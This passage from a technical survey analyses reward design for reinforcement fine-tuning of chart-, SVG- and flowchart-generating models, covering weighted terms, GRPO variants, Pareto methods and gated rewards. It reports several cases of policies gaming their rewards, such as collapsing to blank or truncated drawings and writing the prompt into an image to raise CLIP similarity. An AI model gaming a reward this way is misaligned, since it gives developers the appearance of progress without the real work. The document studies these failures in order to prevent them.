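Code offers a more direct way to measure structural accuracy, because a program can extract the chart's contents and compare them with the reference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, did this in MSRL, their method for training a model to reproduce charts in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Increasing the training set for imitation from 2 million to 2.8 million examples had brought no further gain. They suspect this is because imitation weights every token equally, while only a few tokens in plotting code specify data values or styling.

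Their textual reward first rewrites the generated code in a standard form. It gives a weight of 0.4 to data values, 0.3 to chart type and a combined 0.3 to layout, titles and labels. A value v counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value v* (|v − v*| ≤ 0.05|v*|). Chart type and layout must match exactly. Titles and labels get partial credit based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other.

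These checks catch wrong numbers that would barely change the image. They may miss overlapping labels or an ugly layout. They also work only where a program can find the relevant information. Chen and colleagues had to restrict their reinforcement-learning data to charts whose values are stored in simple lists and dictionaries. They excluded funnel charts and graphs, their closest chart types to flowcharts, because these were unsuitable for this reward.

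SVG allows a more general comparison because the file is already a tree of elements. *REChart* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2026) uses this kind of comparison to train a model that edits charts from written instructions. It renders the generated code as SVG, removes nodes that don't affect the picture, and classifies each path as a geometric shape. It then compares the tree with that of the correct answer by element type, text and colour. The paper doesn't list position or size among the compared attributes, so a bar of the wrong height could still match.

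REChart has two other fidelity terms. The first, CodeBLEU, measures how closely the code resembles the reference code, which brings back some of imitation's bias against equally good alternatives. The second uses an embedding model to compare the new chart with the editing instruction and original image together. This is meant to reward the requested change, but an unedited chart might also score well because it still resembles the original.

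Counting elements can also be useful, because aesthetic scores, such as those from preference models for photographs and art, don't measure whether a diagram is complete. GVR-Coder, another system for generating graphics code, includes an element-count term because its aesthetic reward favoured oversimplified drawings. A count doesn't measure whether the elements are the right ones, so it needs at least one other term beside it.

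### A judge with a rubric

A vision-language model can compare two pictures on several qualities at once. Chen and colleagues ask Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model, for a score out of 100. The rubric gives 20 points each to chart type, text, data and style, and 10 each to layout and clarity. Code that fails to render scores zero. The data criterion covers only the trends and the number of groups, not the labels on axis ticks. A chart with the right shape and the wrong scale could therefore score well, so the textual reward has to cover exact values.

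Chen and colleagues compared this judge with embedding similarity by training separate models without the textual reward. They used ChartMimic, a benchmark that gives one score for details such as text, layout and colour, and another for overall resemblance as rated by a judge model:

| Visual reward | Detail score | Judged resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2 similarity | 75.5 | 79.8 |
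| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with rubric | 77.8 | 81.9 |

DINOv2 gave about half as much improvement as the judge. The judged score favours the rubric because Chen and colleagues took the rubric from the benchmark itself, but the detail score shows the same pattern.

To save compute, their final method starts with the textual reward alone and adds the judge only in a second stage. Training with the textual reward took 240 GPU-hours and reached 78.1 for detail and 82.7 for judged resemblance. Training with the judge alone took 1,344 GPU-hours and reached 79.1 and 84.0. The two-stage version took 576 GPU-hours, less than half as many, and reached 78.6 and 83.8, which kept half of the gain in detail and most of the gain in resemblance. VFIG, a system that converts figures into SVG, uses a rubric judge in place of pixel metrics.

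To choose a judge, Chen and colleagues rated 200 rendered charts by hand. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human ratings best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B came second, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B came last. They conclude that using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge prevents reward hacking. But the charts came from the model before reinforcement fine-tuning, so the judge may agree less with human ratings once training changes the model's output.

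### Code length and rendering

Length terms discourage files that pile up redundant shapes. For an output of L tokens and a reference of L* tokens, Rodriguez and colleagues use

R = 1 − (max(0, L − L*/2) / L*)², clipped to lie between −1 and 1.

A file of the same length as the reference scores 0.75, and a file half that length scores 1. The policy can therefore gain 0.25 on this term by deleting half of a correct drawing. In some runs the files kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the reward kept rising below half the reference length, but according to the printed formula it is flat there, so it neither encourages nor discourages further shortening. They tried giving −1 to anything below half the reference length, but found it more stable to start the term's weight at 0.1 and raise it gradually.

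RefineSVG avoids the bonus for shortening an ordinary file. Its length term is

R = ½(1 + cos πt),

where t is 0 up to 1.5 times the reference length and then rises steadily to 1 at three times that length. Only clearly excessive code loses reward. With the full RefineSVG method, the average output of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from about 8,900 tokens to 634 while every quality measure improved. Very short files still score 1, so the other terms have to penalise missing content.

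The simplest term is whether the code renders, usually scored 1 or 0. Cui and colleagues add it to the total. Liu and colleagues, in RefineSVG, instead replace the whole reward with −0.5 if the file is missing or crashes the renderer, so a broken file cannot earn credit for being short. Neither approach penalises a blank canvas that renders correctly, so the term can stay at its maximum even if the model collapses to near-empty drawings, a failure Yan and colleagues encountered with flowcharts.

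### Weights and reported gains

The gains in this table compare each model after reinforcement fine-tuning with the same model after imitation. They come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Terms and weights | Reported gain | Were the weights ablated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLRF, Rodriguez and colleagues | Pixels, edges, DreamSim, DreamSim on edges, length; the only published weight is 0.1 for length early in training | Pixel error 8.60 → 4.01 | No full comparison; they tested different sets of terms |
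| MSRL, Chen and colleagues | Stage 1: text 1, execution 0.5. Stage 2: text 0.5, judge 0.5, execution 0.5 | Judged resemblance 77.6 → 83.8 | **No**; they compared text, judge and both |
| REChart, Liu and colleagues | CodeBLEU, SVG tree and embedding similarity, 0.33 each; this total is half the reward, and the other half is for efficient reasoning | Overall editing score 73.4 → 79.7 | **No**; they tested only the efficiency reward separately |
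| Chart2SVG, Cui and colleagues | Foreground overlap, SSIM, PSNR and validity, 0.2 each; length penalty 0.04 | PSNR 6.8 → 14.0 dB | **No**; they removed only foreground overlap |
| RefineSVG, Liu and colleagues | Pixels 0.3, DINOv2 0.5, length 0.2 | DINOv2 similarity 0.77 → 0.88 | **No**, not in the main experiments, which also keep all the terms |

The Chart2SVG weights are the effective weights, found by multiplying out its nested formula. The RefineSVG gain is for a version that writes its SVG in one attempt. The full method also shows the model a map of its errors and lets it correct the drawing, which raises the similarity to 0.92.

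These projects give reasonable evidence that the choice of terms matters, particularly for foreground overlap and the rubric judge, but almost none for the exact weights. RefineSVG's weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are a sensible starting point because they worked once, but they have not been shown to be optimal.

### Three drawings to score before training

Developers can find many weak reward terms before training by testing each term against a known target. They use it to score a blank canvas, a truncated drawing and a correct drawing shifted by a few pixels. For most purposes, the shifted drawing should score highest and the blank canvas lowest.

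Suppose the target consists of well-separated black lines, each two pixels wide, covering 5% of a white canvas. The truncated version has half the lines and half the code. The shifted version moves everything two pixels down and two to the right, so that the old and new lines hardly overlap. The formulas above give approximately these scores:

| Term | Blank | Truncated | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
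| Standardised pixel error (RLRF) | 0.00 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Exponential pixel error (RefineSVG) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| PSNR (Chart2SVG) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| SSIM (Chart2SVG) | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Foreground overlap (Chart2SVG) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length (RLRF) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Length (RefineSVG) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code renders | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RefineSVG's pixel term is exp(−3 × MSE), with pixel values between 0 and 1. A blank canvas has a standard deviation of zero, so RLRF's formula would divide by zero. The score of 0.00 assumes the usual remedy of adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Edge maps need the same constant because a blank canvas has no edges.

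On its own, none of these terms ranks the complete but shifted drawing first. The three terms based on pixel error rank it below the blank canvas, because a displaced line counts as two errors, one where the line should be and one where it is. RLRF's length term also ranks it below the blank canvas, because it favours short files. Foreground overlap scores the blank canvas zero, but it dilates the shapes only when counting matches and not when measuring the total area, so the shifted drawing still loses half its score.

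A comparison of elements and text should give the shifted drawing a full score and the truncated one about half, which is a good reason to combine it with a pixel term. No simple formula predicts how embedding models and judges will score these drawings, so developers have to run them on all three. They should also repeat the check on a range of real targets, since a two-pixel shift affects a solid icon much less than a line chart.

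The weighted total needs the same check. In this example, RefineSVG's pixel and length terms together give 0.46 to the blank canvas, 0.48 to the truncated drawing and 0.42 to the shifted one. For the shifted drawing to rank first, the DINOv2 term, which has a weight of 0.5, must score it at least 0.07 above the blank canvas and 0.11 above the truncated drawing. It may well score the blank canvas low enough, but it may not do so for the truncated drawing, because a chart with half its lines missing can still look very much like a chart.

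## What a weight does during training

GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so a reward term's influence depends on how much its scores vary within the group as well as on its weight. Weights such as RefineSVG's 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are therefore not shares of influence. A term with a weight of 0.8 has no effect on a group whose rollouts all score the same on it, while a term with a small weight can decide the ranking if its scores vary widely.

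### The effective weight

Suppose a policy writes four SVG files for one flowchart, and the reward weights visual fidelity at 0.8 and structural accuracy at 0.2. All four files look much like the target, but the second and fourth each have an arrow pointing to the wrong box, so they score 0 on structure.

| Rollout | Fidelity | Structure | Weighted total | Advantage | Advantage if each term is standardised first |
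|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.840 | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.656 | −1.16 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.872 | +1.16 | +0.56 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.688 | −0.81 | +0.87 |

The fidelity scores have a standard deviation of 0.022, which the weight of 0.8 reduces to 0.018. The structure scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, which the weight of 0.2 reduces to 0.10. Structure therefore has more than five times as much effect as fidelity on differences in the combined reward, although its weight is only a quarter as large. Both files with correct structure rank above both files without it.

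The advantage formula shows why. If zᵢₖ is rollout i's score on term k, measured in standard deviations from the group's mean, then

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ σₖ zᵢₖ / σ

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of term k within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. The product wₖσₖ is the term's effective weight. Developers choose wₖ, but σₖ depends on the policy, the prompt and the scoring program.

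The effective weight also changes during training. If a fraction p of rollouts passes a yes-or-no check, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half of them pass, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. As the policy learns to draw correct structures, the effective weight of the structure term falls from 0.10 to 0.02, about the same as that of fidelity, even though the written weights stay the same.

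This isn't necessarily a fault. In a plain weighted sum with weights of 0.8 for fidelity and 0.2 for structure, a correct structure is worth 0.25 points of fidelity. The four files differ by at most 0.06 in fidelity, so the structure term should decide. The problem arises when developers intend the weights to set each score's share of influence, or when they combine scores whose units have no common meaning, such as an aesthetic score and an edit distance.

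### Standardising each term first

Decoupled normalisation turns the written weights into shares of influence. The algorithm subtracts each term's group mean and divides by its group standard deviation before it applies the weights and adds the terms. In the example, the fourth file now has the highest advantage and the first has the lowest (last column of the table).

This is probably the wrong result for a flowchart. The third file has correct structure and is only 0.02 behind the best on fidelity, yet it ranks below a file with a misdirected arrow. Decoupling has changed the trade-off, so correct structure in this group offsets only about 0.011 points of fidelity. With equal weights, the third file would again rank first. A developer therefore can't simply reuse weights chosen for a plain sum with decoupled normalisation. To keep roughly the same balance at the start of training, the developer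 could measure the effective weights on groups from the starting model and use those. Here they would be about 0.15 for fidelity and 0.85 for structure.

The exchange rate also varies from group to group, so decoupled training doesn't maximise any one fixed composite reward. If the fidelity scores had been 0.800, 0.802, 0.804 and 0.806, the decoupled advantages would have been the same, even though such small differences might come only from how the renderer smooths edges.

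Plain GRPO also has this weakness whenever the whole reward hardly varies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*, a study of text-to-image models. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. Dividing by the small standard deviation σ of these scores enlarges their differences, and the update grows in proportion to 1/σ. If the reward model slightly favours dark or saturated images, the update pushes the policy strongly towards producing them.

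To address this, Wang and colleagues compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. This doesn't remove the magnification. If four images have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which standardise to the same values as the four fidelity scores above. Win rates should help mainly because a model that compares two images may judge close cases more reliably than one that scores each image alone, a point Wang and colleagues also make.

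*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends leaving out prompts whose rewards vary little, or adjusting the division by the standard deviation. Another option is to enlarge the tiny constant added to each term's standard deviation to prevent division by zero. A constant of 0.02, close to the spread of the fidelity scores, would roughly halve their standardised values and almost eliminate differences ten times smaller. Wang and colleagues object that shrinking advantages only slows the drift towards a biased score. The objection is fair, but a term whose differences are mostly noise should have little influence anyway.

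### Scaling all the weights at once

The KL penalty gives another way to see what weights do. For a single prompt, suppose training maximises the expected composite reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The sums run over all possible outputs y. Now define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

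J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique optimum. For a weighted sum of rewards, it is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Σₖ wₖ rₖ(y) / β)

Each reward term multiplies an output's probability by a factor. Suppose β = 0.04 and two files are equally likely under the reference model. If they differ only in structure, the correct one ends up exp(0.2/0.04), or about 148, times as likely as the other. If they differ only by 0.02 in fidelity, the better one ends up about 1.5 times as likely.

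Only the ratios wₖ/β appear in the formula, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. Adding terms can have a similar effect by accident. If a developer adds three terms with a weight of 1 each and leaves β unchanged, the total reward may vary more, and the same penalty would constrain the policy less.

In standard GRPO, however, doubling every weight doubles both each rollout's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Only β then controls the strength of the KL penalty. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as in Yan and colleagues' flowchart work, doubling the weights doubles the advantages and weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

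Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the KL penalty's strength vary between prompts. If σ is treated as fixed, dividing the reward by σ is equivalent to keeping the original reward and multiplying β by σ. In the four-file example, σ is 0.093, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0037. As a prompt's rollouts get more similar scores, σ shrinks and the penalty restrains the policy less. The illusory advantage therefore affects the KL penalty too, making it relatively weakest for the prompts whose score differences are least meaningful.

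### GDPO and the tool-calling test

The best-known version of decoupled normalisation comes from NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on text-only language models. The paper's argument starts with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, so each rollout has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1). GRPO gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better rollout has now satisfied both requirements. Decoupled normalisation gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

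Liu and colleagues also argue that decoupling can separate rollouts with equal totals. It can do so with three or more reward terms, but with two equally weighted terms, equal totals make the standardised scores exact opposites, so they cancel and every advantage is still zero. This happens in their example, where three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other.

The GDPO algorithm has three steps:

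1. For each term, compute Aₖ = (rₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ within the group.
2. Add the results using the chosen weights: A = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ.
3. Standardise A over all the rollouts in the training batch.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add reward terms. It uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch, so ±0.71 and ±1.41 remain different. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

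In the main test, models learned to call external tools, such as a weather service, by writing requests in a required format. One reward, either 0 or 1, was for following the format. The other, ranging from −3 to 3, was for choosing the right tool and arguments. The test used two sizes of Qwen2.5, each trained for 100 steps on 4,000 examples with four rollouts per question. Results on a separate benchmark were averaged over five runs.

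| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | **0%** |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO gave a modest improvement, larger for the smaller model. The model trained without dividing by the standard deviation never learned the format and ended up worse at it than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the difference in scale between the two rewards may be a better explanation. When only the format varies within a group, standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the format advantages up to the same size as those in other groups. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the format advantages in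 such a group are at most about 1, while advantages in groups with different correctness scores can be several times larger. The correctness reward did improve in these runs, which fits this explanation.

Dropping the standard deviation doesn't always cause this failure. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on an unweighted sum of accuracy, format and length rewards, and subtracted only the mean. Its average score on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 39.3 to 43.1, and adding the format reward improved four of the five scores. They didn't compare this with dividing by the standard deviation, so the result shows only that the simpler method can work.

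GDPO's advantage is also less consistent elsewhere. In a coding test with three rewards, it matched GRPO's pass rate of 65.6% on one benchmark, and 2.5% of its programs had errors, compared with 3.9% for GRPO. On mathematics, it clearly helped the smallest model, but with the larger models GRPO was slightly more accurate on several benchmarks. Decoupling also doesn't guarantee that changing a weight will have the intended effect. Lowering the weight of a length reward that was easy to satisfy made little difference until the weight was very small.

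### Correlated terms and CorrGRPO

Liu and colleagues treat GRPO's equal advantages for totals of 1 and 2 as lost information. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, see something useful in the same formula. The variance of a sum of rewards includes the covariance of every pair:

σ² = Σₖ σₖ² + 2 Σₖ<ₘ σₖ σₘ ρₖₘ

Here ρₖₘ is the correlation between terms k and m, and the rewards already include any weights. GRPO shrinks the advantages when the terms rise and fall together, because σ is larger, and enlarges them when the terms conflict. Hu and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to adjust the size of updates, but they point out that terms with large scales dominate the adjustment. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total variance, so a strong correlation between the other two has almost no effect.

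CorrGRPO keeps the same numerator, the rollout's total minus the group's mean, but replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / √(Σₖ Σₘ ρₖₘ)

Every rollout in a group has the same denominator, so CorrGRPO does not change the ranking within a group or the effective weights of the terms. In the flowchart example, the third file still ranks first, with an advantage of 0.10 instead of 1.16. The method changes only how much each group contributes to the update. It makes the overall scale of the weights matter again, because doubling the rewards doubles the numerator but leaves the correlations unchanged.

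Hu and colleagues tested it on text-only tasks. For coding, they combined seven rewards, including separate ones for valid syntax, running without errors and passing all tests. These are strongly related, since a program has to run before it can pass. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four coding benchmarks:

| Parameters | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
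| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO was clearly better than GRPO only for the largest model, while CorrGRPO was best for all four models. CorrGRPO also improved average tool-calling scores by about 2 to 3 points over GRPO. In agent tests, it usually gave a better balance between completing tasks and resisting malicious instructions, though one 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with GRPO on the benchmark used for training.

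These results weaken the original argument for GDPO. In GDPO's two-rollout example, CorrGRPO gives advantages of ±0.5 both for totals of 0 and 1 and for totals of 0 and 2. It therefore loses the same information that GDPO was designed to preserve, yet it did better on these tasks. It's also unclear why CorrGRPO works. Its denominator depends much less on the spread of the rewards than GRPO's does, so some of the gain might come from no longer enlarging small differences. A comparison with GRPO without the standard deviation would help to test this, but the main comparisons include only GRPO and GDPO.

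Neither method corrects for correlated terms. If a developer includes two scores that measure nearly the same quality, such as DreamSim on an image and DreamSim on its edges, that quality gets about twice the intended weight. Decoupled normalisation doesn't prevent this because it treats each term separately. Hu and colleagues mention another method, RDPO, which reduces the overlap before adding the terms.

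### Tests on images and captions

*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed decoupled normalisation for text-to-image models shortly before GDPO appeared, to balance rewards such as text accuracy, text colour and visual quality. The paper reports better stability and balance, but its method also changes how rollouts share early denoising steps, so the overall results don't isolate the effect of normalisation.

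Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to identify types of aircraft, flowers and cars from four training images per class. The rewards checked the format and the answer. Their multi-reward normalisation (MRN) is GDPO without the final batch step:

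| Training | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, GRPO | 74.0% | 68.6% | 94.7% |
| All parameters, MRN | 75.1% | 70.7% | 95.1% |
| Small added modules (LoRA), GRPO | 75.6% | 74.1% | 95.7% |
| Small added modules (LoRA), MRN | 76.3% | 75.6% | 96.3% |

All six comparisons favour MRN, though the differences are small enough that repeated runs would be useful. Zhu and colleagues' explanation, that the format reward reaches its maximum early and then dominates the total, is less convincing, because a reward that is the same for every rollout has no effect under GRPO. If one rollout in eight still fails the format check, MRN increases the format reward's influence, because the failed rollout gets a standardised format score of −2.65.

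The largest effect comes from image captioning. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, used three rewards: precision, the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something visible; recall, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers; and the quality of the writing. They evaluated a 3-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures whether a caption helps to answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs. All the trained versions in this table use equal weights, except where one weight is zero:

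| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards summed, then standardised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Rewards standardised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Standardised separately, no precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Standardised separately, no writing reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

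With the plain sum, reinforcement fine-tuning made the model worse on every benchmark. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the detail lost in combining the rewards into one number. Another possibility, given the short captions, is that precision had the largest effective weight, since a caption with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The spread of each reward within groups would show whether this happened.

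The last two rows show that each reward guards against a different fault. Without the writing reward, the captions became nearly three times as long as the original model's and did badly in pairwise comparisons, while the other two scores rose slightly.

For their main results, Ye and colleagues set the weights to 0.1 for precision and 0.3 for each of the others. DCScore fell to 50.8 and CapArena rose to −3.8, as expected with a lower weight on precision. This is only weak evidence that the exact weights matter, because what appears to be the same equal-weight model scores −12.0 on CapArena in one of their comparisons and −19.0 in another.

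Decoupled normalisation is a sensible choice when the scores have unrelated scales and real differences within groups. The captioning result supports trying it, though the flowchart example is a good reason to inspect the effective weights first, whichever method is in use.

### What a weighted sum can reach

Even with the right effective weights, a weighted sum may not favour the output that people want. For example, a model that draws posters containing text might be able to make only three kinds. Type A has perfect text but looks terrible, so it scores 1 for text and 0 for appearance. Type B scores 0 for text and 1 for appearance. Type C scores 0.4 on both and is usable.

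All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other type is at least as good on both scores and better on one. But no weighted sum ranks C first. With weights w and 1 − w, C always scores 0.4, while either A or B scores at least 0.5. If C scored 0.6 on both, it would rank first for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Averages make this harder to notice. A policy that draws A half the time and B the other half averages 0.5 on both scores, which is better than always drawing C. Because a stochastic policy can mix its outputs this way, every Pareto-optimal trade-off between average scores maximizes some weighted sum. But people usually want each poster to be usable, which the average doesn't measure. A reward that multiplies the two scores would give A and B zero and C 0.16.

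Such trade-offs also make the policy sensitive to small changes in weight. With β = 0.04 and a reference model that produces all three types equally often, equal weights make A and B each about 48% of the output and C about 4%. Raising the text weight from 0.5 to 0.6 makes A about 148 times as likely as B. A developer searching for a weight that gives balanced posters could get mostly ugly posters at one value and mostly illegible ones at the next.

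### Alternatives to one fixed weight

The simplest alternative is to change the weights during training. Rodriguez and colleagues introduced their length term gradually. *What to Edit Next* (2026) uses feedback instead of a fixed schedule. It trains a model to suggest follow-up edits to an image, using five separately standardised rewards. After each batch, the algorithm updates running averages for the length and diversity of the suggestions and adjusts those two weights, within limits, to keep the averages near their targets. This suits qualities for which the developer knows what level is acceptable. Because the weights change, composite rewards from early and late in training aren't comparable, so each term needs to be plotted separately.

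A related approach treats one quality as a constraint. Hu and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, which maximises a language model's helpfulness subject to a safety requirement and updates the weight on safety during training. A developer has to set the required level of safety, which may be easier than deciding how much safety is worth a point of helpfulness.

Pareto methods try to avoid weights by comparing outputs on all the reward terms at once. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this in *POCA* to images containing text, where they found that rewards for legibility and for agreement with the prompt often conflicted. One rollout dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Within each group, POCA reinforces the rollouts that aren't dominated by any other and discourages those that don't dominate any other. The rest get an advantage of zero.

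In the flowchart example, this puts the third and fourth files in the top set and the first and second in the bottom set, whatever the weights. This doesn't settle whether the fourth file's extra 0.02 of fidelity makes up for its wrong arrow, although a user might want it to. Fan and colleagues' algorithm also calculates a combined advantage for each rollout it keeps, so the rewards still have to be combined somehow. They report improvements in text accuracy, agreement with the prompt and human-preference scores, but POCA also presents prompts roughly from easy to hard, which may account for some of the improvement.

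Pareto sorting becomes less selective as reward terms are added. If the scores are continuous and independent, an average of 2.7 out of 8 rollouts are undominated with two terms, and 6.7 with five. By symmetry, the bottom set is just as large on average, so with five terms most rollouts belong to both sets and the comparison does little to identify which to reinforce. Real scores are often correlated, which reduces the problem, but the method still seems best suited to two or three terms.

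*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes several other versions for text-to-image models. Parrot trains on samples that are better across all the rewards, and BalancedPO picks the better of two images by a vote across the rewards. The vote ignores how large each difference is, so two trivial improvements can outweigh one serious defect. The paper's own method steers batches of images towards the Pareto frontier without paired examples.

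Developers can also postpone the choice of weights until after training. In an approach known as rewarded soups, they fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = Σₖ λₖ θₖ, where the λₖ add up to 1

Averaging the weights of models trained on separate reward terms requires a full training run for each term, but developers can then test many mixtures without training again. The Arena recipe for image generation also averages model weights.

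The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives a reason to expect this to work. If each copy reaches its own optimum, its policy is proportional to π_ref exp(rₖ/β). Raising each policy to the power λₖ and multiplying them together gives

Πₖ πₖ^λₖ ∝ π_ref exp(Σₖ λₖ rₖ / β)

This is exactly the optimum for a weighted sum with weights λₖ. Averaging parameters approximates multiplying probabilities if fine-tuning has changed the model only slightly, but the approximation gets worse as the copies move further apart. Each copy also trains without the other rewards to restrain it, so it may learn to exploit its own reward. For instance, a copy trained only on CLIP similarity might write the prompt across the picture, as Rodriguez and colleagues' policy did, and averaging could reduce this behavior without eliminating it.

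## When one term is easier to earn: gates instead of weights

A weighted sum rewards each quality separately, so a policy can earn an easy term without attempting a difficult one. In the flowchart project, for example, Yan and colleagues first summed three terms, which rewarded rendering, matching the length of the reference file, and resembling the target image. The policy learned to write short SVG files that rendered reliably but showed almost nothing.

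A blank canvas scored well for two reasons. It earned the full rendering term, and because most of a flowchart is white, it also did well on resemblance, measured by the cosine similarity of DINOv2 features.

### Subtracting the blank canvas and adding a gate

The first repair rescales the similarity score so that a blank canvas earns nothing:

fidelity = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), clipped to lie between 0 and 1

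Here s is the output's similarity to the target, and s₀ is the similarity of a blank canvas to the same target. Yan and colleagues calculate s₀ separately for every target because a sparse diagram looks more like a blank canvas than a dense one does.

The second repair is a gate, a rule that pays one reward term only if another condition is met. The reward becomes

R = render × fidelity

where render is 1 if the file renders and 0 if it doesn't. Rendering is now necessary for a reward but earns nothing by itself. Yan and colleagues also dropped the length term. Near-empty files already score close to zero, and files that run on without ending fail to render.

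An example with invented numbers shows why both repairs matter. Suppose a blank drawing always renders and has a similarity of 0.6 to the target. A serious attempt renders half the time and has a similarity of 0.85 when it does. The average rewards are:

| Reward | Blank drawing | Serious attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering and similarity, weighted 0.5 each | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| The same, with the blank score subtracted | 0.50 | 0.41 |
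| Gate, without subtraction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Gate and subtraction | 0 | 0.31 |

Only the last reward scores the serious attempt above the blank drawing. With the gate alone, the attempt would have to render more than 71% of the time to score higher.

A developer could instead keep the sum, subtract the blank score and reduce the weight on rendering. Let fidelity have a weight of 1 and rendering a weight of v, and let p be the share of serious attempts that render. The blank drawing earns v. The attempt earns p(v + 0.625) on average, because its rescaled fidelity is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625. The attempt is therefore better only if

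v < 0.625 p / (1 − p)

v must stay below 0.625 if half the attempts render, and below 0.07 if only one in ten does. A weight of 0.5 would be safe for the easier diagrams but would favour blank drawings for the harder ones. Most training sets contain both, so without the gate the developer would have to choose the weight for the hardest diagrams, where the policy's success rate is lowest and least certain.

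Developers can make the same comparison before training by scoring test drawings and checking whether the starting model's average attempt on its hardest prompts scores higher than the simplest output that satisfies the easy terms.

### Results on flowcharts

Yan and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on their benchmark of 1,000 diagrams, which they split by the length of the reference file. The table gives the share of files that rendered:

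| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.0% |
| Imitation, then summed reward | 74.4% | 59.3% | 40.5% |
| Imitation, then gate and subtraction | 84.0% | 75.6% | 55.0% |

The summed reward made more files render but seems to have made the drawings worse. LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference for which lower is better, rose from 0.663 to 0.690 on easy diagrams and from 0.716 to 0.759 on medium ones. The evaluation assigns the full penalty to any file that fails to render, so these averages should have fallen if the drawings had stayed as good. With the gated reward, LPIPS fell to 0.596 on easy diagrams and 0.618 on medium ones. A language model that rated the SVG code for structure, flow and style gave the final model 51.9 out of 100, compared with 33.5 after imitation. The reward did not use that rating, which makes it better evidence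 than DINOv2 similarity.

Yan and colleagues credit the gate for the improvement over the summed reward. But the gated run also drops the length term, and they don't report a run with only one of the two changes, so their comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. The results support the two changes together, and the argument for each one separately is mainly the arithmetic above.

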